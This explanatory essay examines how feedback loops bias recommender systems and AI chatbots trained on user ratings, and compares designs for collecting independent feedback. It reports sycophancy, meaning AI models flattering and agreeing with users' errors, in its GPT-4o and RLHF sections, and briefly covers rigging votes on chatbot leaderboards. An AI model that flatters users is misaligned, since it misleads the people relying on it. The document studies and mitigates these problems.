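Product logs hold far more choices than experiments do, but they record only choices among the options the product offered. Suppose a video site shows film A to 9,000 people and film B to 1,000, and one in ten people in each group watches the film. The log then holds 900 views of A and 100 of B, even though the films are equally appealing. Dividing each film's views by the number of people shown it corrects for this only if the two audiences have similar tastes, but a recommender selects the audience for each film based on predicted differences in taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this mixing of taste and exposure algorithmic confounding.

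The evidence comes from a simulation of 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user picked one, based on their own taste and each item's position in a personal list. Position mattered so much that a user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it was worth more than six times as much to them. Some recommenders learned from the users' choices only once, while others retrained after every round on all choices so far, including those their own lists had influenced.

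When the recommender was trained only once, users with similar tastes made slightly more similar choices than they would have with perfect recommendations, but this extra similarity soon faded. With constant retraining, it kept growing, and users got no more value from their choices. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of others with similar tastes.

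So a feedback loop can narrow choices even if nobody's taste changes. It is unclear whether this happens on a real site, where viewers have never heard of most of the catalogue. The simulated users know, on average, 98% of what an item is worth to them before they pick it, so they have little to learn from a list and can easily make worse choices by following it.

Confounding also biases the usual test of a recommender, which measures how well it predicts logged choices held out of the training data. People made those choices under the old recommender, so a new recommender scores better if it resembles the old one.

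### Do recommenders narrow what people choose?

Netflix has measured how much of its viewing depends on what users are shown. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of choice to the viewing of two million users in the United States. They treated differences in what similar users saw as random, and checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed the recommendations. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch between correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results.

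Showing a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. On the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, that gives the title a lead of about 1.1, though it may be no better than its rivals. Zielnicki and colleagues then compared the users to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who don't see it recommended. About half of the difference in viewing (51%) exists because the first group was already more likely to watch the title. Another 7% is the effect that a recommendation has on anybody, and the remaining 42% arises because recommendations work better on the people Netflix picks for them. That 42% is hard to classify because these people could be discovering something they like, which would make the log a more accurate record of their tastes, or they could be easier to steer.

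The same model gives some support to the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, at least for older technology. If Netflix went back to recommending whatever is popular, or to matrix factorisation, its method a decade ago, people would watch less and the range of titles watched would shrink considerably. Random recommendations would cut viewing by 16% and barely widen the range compared with the current system. If the current recommender were narrowing choices severely, random lists should widen them more. But the model can't show what these people would like if they had never used Netflix's recommendations.

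An experiment with 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025 supports the same conclusion (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*). A control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the others received every improvement as Netflix released it. The improved recommender raised total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, but obscure titles gained almost nothing. Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender defaults to hits when it has too little data about a title, and that a better one needs less data before it can stop doing so.

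The researchers all worked for Netflix at the time, and the experiment compares two recommenders with each other, not with having no recommender. It also measures total viewing, which can become more varied while each person's viewing becomes less varied, or the reverse. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes field findings as often conflicting: recommenders can widen what individuals explore while concentrating demand overall, and some research finds that people's listening becomes less diverse over time. By contrast, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that personalised recommendations at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten led readers to more varied articles and away from already popular ones.

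The best field evidence of a stuck value estimate comes from a bedtime campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). In 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the recommender slightly boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a user had been shown one, so it changed at most one video in a feed of about 400 a day.

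Late-night use in the boosted group rose by almost 15% that week. Eight weeks later, after the boost had ended, it was still 3.6% above the control group's. Recommendations had also shifted toward videos about games and anime and away from those about books, farming and cars.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and never collected enough evidence to revise the estimate. Greedy choice can cause this kind of lock-in. The campaign ended it by unintentionally forcing some exploration.

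The randomised comparison establishes that the campaign had lasting effects. The explanation is less secure, because the researchers used the recommender's feeds to infer what it had learned. In the following weeks, the share of celebrity entertainment in the recommendations was only 0.6% higher in relative terms, while the share of games was 3.9% higher. This fits poorly with the idea that users had been missing celebrity content. A change in habits could produce a similar pattern. If the videos led some people to stay up, and people watch different things at 3 a.m., the recommendations would have changed to match. It is also unclear whether the users were better off, because the platform was trying to get them to go to bed and the recommender got better at keeping them awake.

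### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

There is much less field evidence on chatbots. Qiu and colleagues, whose model of double-counted evidence has a threshold for lock-in, also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat. This public dataset contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through a free website over about a year.

The researchers reasoned that if people and the model were reinforcing each other's ideas, the ideas in people's own messages should become less varied. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the trunk. The diversity score is based on the smallest branch that holds two randomly chosen concepts. It is near 1 if that branch is usually the whole tree, which means the concepts have little in common, and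 0 if all the concepts are identical. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

The score is on a logarithmic scale that gives great weight to repetition. If one pair in every 1,000 were identical and the rest were unrelated, the score would be only about 0.45. A modest rise in the number of people pasting in similar requests could therefore lower the score noticeably, even if everyone else's messages stayed just as varied. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, which should exclude the most obvious cases.

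Over the year, diversity on value-laden topics fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. A loop that steadily narrowed people's ideas should have lowered diversity in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some users may have learned to do more with the model, which would raise diversity.

The paper's second test examines what happened when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If new versions learn from recent users and pass on what they learned, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at each switch. The test, a regression kink design, checks for such a bend and assumes that everything else affecting people's messages changes smoothly. Three switches had enough data, and on the main measure the trend bent downwards at all three. These bends mean that diversity began to fall faster or rise more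 slowly. They don't show the sudden drops described in the paper's abstract.

Other measures gave weaker results. At the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch, only two of the six measures showed a significant downward bend. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check whether the bends were only due to different people arriving. All six estimates of the effect of a version change were negative, but only two were significant. The estimate for the main measure was not significant (p = 0.07).

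Even a clear bend at every switch would have several possible explanations. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities and manner as well as in the human data it has learned from, and any of these can change what people ask it. The analysis has no comparison group of users who stayed on the old version. It also measures which subjects people bring up, and people can converge on a subject while disagreeing about it. The data can't establish lock-in because they don't show which views were mistaken or whether people would have dropped those views when they met contrary evidence.

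Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage. They note that AI companies could run the decisive experiment by randomly assigning users to different versions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a chatbot trained on users' ratings is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering people. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including a reward based on those ratings, fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about each user. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

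Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests and a small user trial gave good results. None of the tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the user trial's results. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

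People rate answers in their own conversations without seeing how others rated theirs, so this was not an information cascade. The ratings probably reflected how people felt when they read the answers. But many of them preferred answers that agreed with them, and collecting more ratings does not average out a shared preference.

The trial repeated the mistake because it judged the new model partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers people preferred, which gave the test the same bias as the training. OpenAI's two favourable results were therefore much weaker evidence than two independent results would have been. The testers' vague unease was more informative because they were asking a different question, whether the model behaved as it should.

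The quick reversal shows that the error wasn't locked in. It is weaker evidence that such loops correct themselves, because people had to overrule the metrics to fix it, and OpenAI still had the old model to go back to. The change was also abrupt enough to notice over a weekend. If the same shift had arrived in small steps over a dozen updates, each trial would have compared a model with one that was almost as flattering, and users would have had time to get used to it. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

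### What the ratings contain

A rating is useful only if the person had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field has spent years on how to combine ratings without checking whether raters had one. They looked in two public datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

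In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. It included three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. When a person rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

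Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 inconsistent ratings from PRISM by cause and attributed 25 of them to people having no real preference. The sample included only inconsistent ratings, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often people give ratings without a real preference.

Empty ratings do limited damage if they are random. Suppose 80% of raters with a real preference choose answer A over answer B, but 30% of all raters have no preference and choose at random. A then gets 71% of the votes, and its lead in the fitted scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. The scores understate how much people like A, but they still rank A first, and more votes make the ranking more certain.

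Ghafouri and colleagues argue that real inconsistency is worse than this because it skews ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this large effect may come from the scale itself. Somebody who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency tends to keep severe raters and discard moderate ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves models trained on the remaining ratings.

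Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a bias in the ratings and work out what training does with it. In the idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training multiplies the probability of each answer by

$$e^{\beta r}$$

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. (This β belongs to the training, unlike the one that measures how reliably people choose.) The total is then rescaled to 100%. If agreeing answers tend to have higher rewards than correcting ones, training makes agreement more common, and pushing harder generally makes it more common still.

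Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference gives the agreeing answer a reward 0.41 higher than the correcting answer. If all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers the other, the trained model agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 66% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. The value estimate accurately records the raters' mild preference in all three cases, but the model's behaviour becomes lopsided because training optimises for the higher reward even when its lead is slight.

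Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor replies that agree with a user's error. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, had a language model write 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

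The scores came from reward models rather than people, and the questions had right answers, so the percentages don't carry over to live ratings or matters of taste. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because that person is likely to share the mistake in it. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons collect the most biased ratings, since only the person in the conversation can press them.

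Developers commonly check the quality of ratings by measuring how often raters agree. This can identify careless raters, but it misses errors that all raters share, because those errors increase agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose one such error. Paid raters often work for the same few contractors, under similar pressure, and some see distressing material. If strain makes people favour answers that offer immediate comfort, whole groups of raters could start to favour them together.

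The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but contains no new data from raters. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, whose work is related but different. The paper's figures are illustrative, such as the calculation that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, have an effective sample size of about 48.

A shared bias would shift the estimate even if the raters were independent. If strain affects a fifth of the ratings and makes people 15 percentage points likelier to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. That shift would be easy to miss in a table of agreement rates, but it gives comforting answers a lead of 0.12, which at β = 10 more than triples their odds relative to the alternatives.

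Asking people the same question twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would reveal the effect of strain on their ratings only if their state had changed in between, because a rater who is always under strain answers consistently. An audit would have to compare ratings from the start and end of a shift, or from before and after a run of disturbing material, which would require records of who rated what and when.

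Companies hold such records but seldom release them. In 2026, Meta and Netflix published more about results than about raters. Meta's account of its AI characters focuses on gains in engagement. Netflix says it regularly withholds improvements from a small share of its members to measure long-term progress. Those members still choose from the older recommender's lists, so their choices can't show what people would watch without a recommender.

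## Ways of collecting feedback that keep choices independent

A company that wants to know what people would choose without its influence has to let some of them choose without it, and this is easiest at the start. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studies a herding model in which some people, the "guinea pigs" of the paper's subtitle, have to decide early, before there is a crowd to follow.

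In the simple binary model, users choose between a warm and a blunt assistant, and each user's private signal is right 70% of the time. If 25 people choose without seeing each other's choices, each follows their own signal, and the majority is wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 15.5% for a cascade. When the company publishes the result, later users will mostly follow it, which starts a new cascade, but one based on 25 signals instead of two. After a vote as close as 13 to 12, the next user's own signal still matters, which lowers the eventual error rate to about 1.2%.

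The 25 users who choose alone make an average of 7.5 mistakes between them, compared with about 4.4 if they chose one at a time and watched each other. But the error rate of every later user falls by almost 14 percentage points, so after about 23 later users the scheme has prevented more mistakes than it added. If signals are right only 51% of the time, however, a majority of 25 is wrong 46% of the time, hardly better than a cascade, and it takes about 11,000 independent choosers to get the error down to 1.7%.

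Sgroi considers the scheme from both a firm's and society's standpoint, and explains promotions as an attempt to overcome the herd and raise sales. A free trial can therefore produce independent choices even if the firm only wants customers. But a firm with a poor product has little reason to publish an honest verdict from its early users.

Even a benevolent planner can do only so much by hiding earlier choices. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026), a planner decides how much of the record of earlier choices each person sees, and can also pay people. For the class of signals the theorem covers, if learning is inefficient without the planner, no disclosure policy alone makes it efficient. Adding payments helps only if they are substantial and go to infinitely many people. But the theorem concerns an endless sequence of people, in which even a 1% error rate produces mistakes forever.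 A company that only needs a good estimate from its first few thousand users has an easier job.

Those users have to resemble the people who come later, but the first people to try a new assistant may be enthusiasts. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from stratified sampling and the methods used to select members of citizens' assemblies. They also mention letting people delegate their feedback to someone else. Delegation would reduce independence, since 1,000 people who delegate to ten others supply at most ten independent votes.

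### Record the choice before showing anything

A company can also get independent answers from later users by recording each person's choice before showing them the tally or the system's advice. If people then change their minds, the company stores the revised choice separately and uses only the original to estimate values. The difference between the two choices measures how much people defer, which is close to the trust parameter in the model by Qiu and colleagues.

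Seeing an AI's answer first changes what people record. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators labelled quotes, a task on which people can reasonably disagree. When they reviewed GPT-4's suggested labels, the overlap between the human majority's labels and GPT-4's rose by at least 40%. The annotators liked the suggestions, rating them 1.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of the extra overlap may come from suggestions that people were right to accept, but a developer who tested GPT-4 against these labels would overestimate how well it agrees with people.

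*Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people check an AI's labels on tables of emissions data, a task with right answers. People who liked AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Those who disliked it sometimes changed labels that were already right, but they were more accurate overall. The AI's performance on the first three tables made no difference to how people treated the next seven, so they don't seem to have adjusted their trust in response to it.

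Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, built a preference dataset using the safer order, in which people judge before they see AI help. They asked 599 people to compare two messages that an AI agent might send for a user, and to mark whether each one leaked private information or left out something necessary. After committing to these labels, a preference, and a written reason, each person saw an AI-written comparison of the details in each message, without a verdict, and could revise their answers. Two people who judged the same pair agreed on the better message 78.1% of the time. Because everyone committed first, we can't tell from that figure how much the order mattered.

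AI also influenced the dataset before anyone voted. Three language models wrote the messages and screened the pairs. They kept a pair only if all three flagged at least one message as leaking something and a majority picked the same message as better. People never saw the pairs without a majority pick, where human judgment might have added the most.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes a public website that uses the same order on a larger scale. A visitor asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site hides the names until after the vote, so a model can't win votes just because its brand is famous. The site collected more than 240,000 votes in its first several months.

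People who commit to a choice early may not have a stable preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that researchers swapped annotators' preferences and the annotators failed to notice. The paper recommends having people state their criteria before they choose. Someone who knows that a tally is coming may also skim the two answers and wait for it. The written reason that Tamber and colleagues require should help with both problems, but annotators will give fewer answers per hour.

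### Keep a random holdout

Much feedback comes from ordinary use, when there is no convenient time to ask people what they prefer before the system influences them. A company can instead pick a small group of users at random, remove the system's influence from what they see, and record what they choose. With about 1,070 independent answers, the company can estimate the share of users who would choose an option to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, whether the product has a million users or a billion.

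That number applies to one question and one population. A company that wants the same precision for each of ten kinds of user needs about 10,700 answers. The answers must also be independent, since a correlation of 0.01 between them would reduce the effective sample size of 1,070 answers to about 92.

A holdout loses value once its members have been influenced elsewhere. Suppose 60% of people would choose blunt answers on their own, but only 30% would after using the company's warm assistant. If a third of the holdout have used it at work, 50% of the holdout will choose blunt answers. A larger holdout would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The company would also underestimate its own influence, because the gap between the holdout and everyone else would be 20 points instead of 30. If the whole holdout had been influenced, there would be no gap, and the assistant would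 seem to have had no effect.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes two ways the treatment group can influence the control group in ordinary product experiments. People in the control group respond to posts that friends in the treatment group have liked. The control group's recommender may also train on data from both groups, so the new system affects what the old one shows. Training the control system only on its own group's data would prevent the second kind of influence but leave it much less data to learn from.

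Keeping choices independent gets harder over time. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, calls long-term holdbacks the gold standard but reports that evidence on how effects develop is scarce, partly because long experiments cost so much. As new users arrive, the population drifts away from the original sample. A company can replace old members of the holdback group with newcomers, but many newcomers to one chatbot will already have used another.

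When a feature connects two users, people outside the holdout also lose some use of it, because the company has to switch it off for any pair with at least one user in the holdout. In the set-up of *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026), holding out a tenth of users means the others lose the feature in about a tenth of their connections.

A pure holdout is impossible for a chatbot because people have to read its answers to choose between them. The closest substitute is to give holdout members warm and blunt answers equally often and in random order. The value estimate then doesn't affect what they see, though the answers might still change their tastes.

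### Reweight by the chance of being shown

A company that has to give most users its usual recommendations can still correct for unequal exposure, provided it records how likely each option was to appear. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapt a technique from survey sampling and medical statistics. Each response counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being collected:

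$$\hat{L} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shown}} \frac{y_i}{P_i}$$

Here yᵢ is 1 if user i liked the option and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ is the probability that the system would show it to that user. The sum estimates how many likes the option would get if everyone saw it.

Suppose the system shows option A to 900 of 1,000 users and option B to the other 100. A gets 450 likes and B gets 60, so raw likes favour A. Dividing each count by the share of users who saw that option (0.9 for A, 0.1 for B) gives 500 for A and 600 for B. But this correction makes the estimate noisier, because each like for B now counts as ten. B leads by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is still unclear which option is better.

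The logged probabilities are needed when the system chooses which users see each option. Suppose blunt answers please 80% of 1,000 technical users and 40% of 1,000 others, which is 60% overall. The system shows them to half of the technical users and a twentieth of the others. It gets 400 likes from the technical users and 20 from the others, or 76% of the people who saw the answers. Reweighting divides each group's likes by its probability of being shown the answers. This gives 400/0.5 + 20/0.05 = 1,200 likes out of 2,000, which is the correct 60%.

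Schnabel and colleagues tested reweighting on Yahoo's song ratings. About 15,400 users had rated songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs picked at random. Reweighting cut the mean squared error of predictions for the random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller dataset of 290 people rating coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

Nobody had logged the probabilities for the songs, so the team estimated them using 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700 in all. These made more than 300,000 self-selected ratings far more useful, which is a good argument for collecting some random data even if a company can't collect much.

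Chatbot Arena has shown voters some pairings of models more often than others. LMSYS, the group that built the site, said in an early report, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that it first favoured pairings it expected to be well matched and later switched to uniform sampling. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a sampling rule that depends on the votes collected so far, so past votes affect which comparisons people see next. Yet the Bradley–Terry model behind the rankings assumes unbiased sampling, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out. Logging the probability of each pairing would let analysts correct for at least the uneven sampling.

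Reweighting fails for options that the system never shows, because it would have to divide by zero. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) studies search results below a cut-off that no user sees. It adapts the economist James Heckman's method, which models how items are selected and so can also use the unseen ones. But this replaces missing evidence with assumptions about the selection, and if a chatbot has stopped writing blunt answers, any estimate of their appeal would have to depend entirely on those assumptions. The alternative is to show every option some of the time. If a blunt answer appears 1% of the time, the company needs about 107,000 users to estimate its appeal to within 3 percentage points.

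Reweighting also doesn't undo changes in people's opinions. If a "most popular" label sways people, or a year of warm answers has altered their tastes, the corrected figure accurately describes opinions that still reflect that influence.

Users also make their own selections, with probabilities the company can't log. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) shows that this can mislead a site permanently. Suppose hotel A is worth 7 out of 10 to a typical guest and hotel B is worth 6. For each hotel, one guest in ten has a private reason to like it, such as its location, and values it 3 points higher. If the site displays the true scores, guests choose B only when they have a reason to like B and none to like A. B's average rating is then 9 and A's is 7.3, so a site that averages ratings will move B to the top. More data won't help, and neither will standard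 exploration algorithms, because their scores converge on the same averages.

Schmit and Riquelme suggest asking guests instead how the hotel compared with their expectations. B's guests expected a 9 and got a 9, so they report no difference and the site leaves B's score at 6. With this kind of feedback, the site in their model doesn't need to explore deliberately as long as tastes vary enough, because some guest always has a reason to try each hotel. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but they didn't test the idea on people. It requires guests to remember what they expected, and it can't work for clicks or viewing time, which sites record without asking users anything.

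### Ask people to predict one another

The designs so far try to stop people from influencing each other, but independent people can still make the same mistake if most of them lack the same piece of knowledge. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

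One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because the city is large and famous. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people will get it wrong.

Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. Everyone knows these figures and starts out thinking both cases equally likely. Someone who leans towards yes should predict that 78% of people will say yes, and someone who leans towards no should predict 66%. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% actually say yes, while the average prediction is 73%. "No" gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 27%, so the method correctly picks "no". A majority vote would give the wrong answer however many people took part.

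Across 490 questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was largest on state capitals, at 48%. On general knowledge it was 14%, partly because people mostly predicted nearly even splits on those questions, which left little room for surprises.

In the experiment on art prices, an average professional shown a $100,000 artwork correctly priced it above $30,000 about 30% of the time, but the majority of a panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The method of Prelec and colleagues corrects this by, in effect, discounting the shared knowledge, so that about 25% of the votes is enough to classify a work as expensive.

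Unlike market prices, tastes may not have a right answer. Suppose 60% of users sincerely prefer warm answers to blunt ones, but users predict on average that 73% do. "Blunt" is then the surprisingly popular answer because it gets more votes than predicted, and choosing it would give most users the manner they like less. The gap between votes and predictions shows only that users misjudge each other's tastes. It could still be a useful warning, since people who overestimate the size of the majority may defer to it when they can see what it chose.

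Whether a vote on two chatbot answers has a correct result depends on what the vote is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have the authority to decide. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, fits the first role, because the team screened annotators partly by how often they agreed with its own rankings. The correct result is then what the designers would say, and a knowledgeable minority could be right about that. If users have the authority to decide, the fact that their majority was predictable is no reason to overrule it.

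*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested the method on language models' answers, using statistics to estimate what each answer implied about the others, and found it no better than a majority vote. Other work uses people's or models' predictions to reward honesty rather than to pick an answer. The Bayesian truth serum, an earlier method of Prelec's, scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores about 0.4 and "yes" about −0.2.

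*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) turns this score into a training reward, and notes that it can fail in very small groups. With three respondents, honesty isn't always the best strategy, and a prediction of exactly 0% or 100% can make the score infinitely bad, so the training limits extreme predictions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) trains models with a related method called peer prediction, which guarantees honesty only if everyone starts with the same beliefs. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use, and it is especially unrealistic for questions of value.

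### The designs compared

| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost or weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early independent choosers | Copying | Early users make more mistakes | Theory |
| Choice before disclosure | Deference to tallies or advice | Extra step; people may answer carelessly | Experiments on AI suggestions; used in preference datasets |
| Random holdout | Influence that logs can't reveal | Older or worse service; members get influenced elsewhere | Common in industry, though seldom free of all recommendations |
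| Logged probabilities and reweighting | Unequal exposure | Noisy estimates; useless for options never shown | Large gains for songs, small for coats |
| Predicting others' answers | Knowledge that only a minority has | Needs a correct answer | Fewer errors by people; no gain in a test on language models |
| "Undecided" message | Obedience that reveals nothing | People must understand the message | Theory and simulation |
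| Focus groups | Giving up on a good option too early | Early users see fewer results | Theory and simulation |
| Slower updating | An AI that learns its own influence | Estimates go out of date | Theory |
| Local aggregators | Uninformed majorities outweighing experts | Someone must decide who knows what | Theory |
| Reference data | Options disappearing from the output | The mix may be the company's guess | Theory and simulated users |

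A company could combine several of these methods by showing every option at least occasionally, logging the probability of showing each one, and asking for a choice before revealing any tally. This would address both missing exposure and deference. But these steps would not remove a preference that all independent raters share, such as a liking for flattery.

### Worse service, consent and manipulation

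Early choosers and holdout members get worse service so that others can get better service. The total loss may be small, since 1,070 people are about 0.1% of a million users, but it falls on the same people for as long as the holdout lasts. Rotating people through the holdout would be fairer, but everyone who rotates in has already used the system, which may have influenced their choices. Fixes for dangerous advice should go to everyone at once, even if this spoils the comparison.

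Asking for consent changes who takes part. If the company compares volunteers in a holdout with everyone else, it can't separate the system's influence from the differences between volunteers and other people. It should ask for consent first, then randomise among those who agree. This makes the comparison fair, although the result describes only the sort of person who agrees. Paid annotators avoid this problem because they know they are supplying feedback, but they may have little in common with the product's users and may share the strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn about.

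Small samples are also easier to manipulate. If five of the 25 early choosers are fake accounts that always back the worse assistant, the chance of a wrong majority rises from 1.7% to 23%. Reweighting can make this worse, because a fake like for an option with a 1% chance of appearing counts as 100 likes. A company can make manipulation harder by picking participants itself, so an attacker can't simply volunteer. Chatbot Arena lets visitors vote and relies on hiding the models' names to prevent manipulation, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that a determined voter can work out which model wrote an answer.

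### Keeping the benefits of learning from others

Hiding earlier choices deprives people of useful information, since in the binary model even a cascade is right more often than someone who chooses alone. Recording each person's initial choice before showing them the earlier ones avoids most of this loss, because they can still see what others chose before making their final decision.

People who answer independently can end up better informed than people who see each other's choices, because a company that collects independent answers, along with the reasons for them, has something close to people's private signals and can publish that information.

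When a choice is hard to reverse, such as having an operation or taking a job, people should see everything relevant before they decide. An assistant could still ask which way they are leaning before it gives its advice. Some people will answer carelessly because nothing depends on it yet. Others may feel bound by their answer, so the assistant should make clear that they can change their minds.
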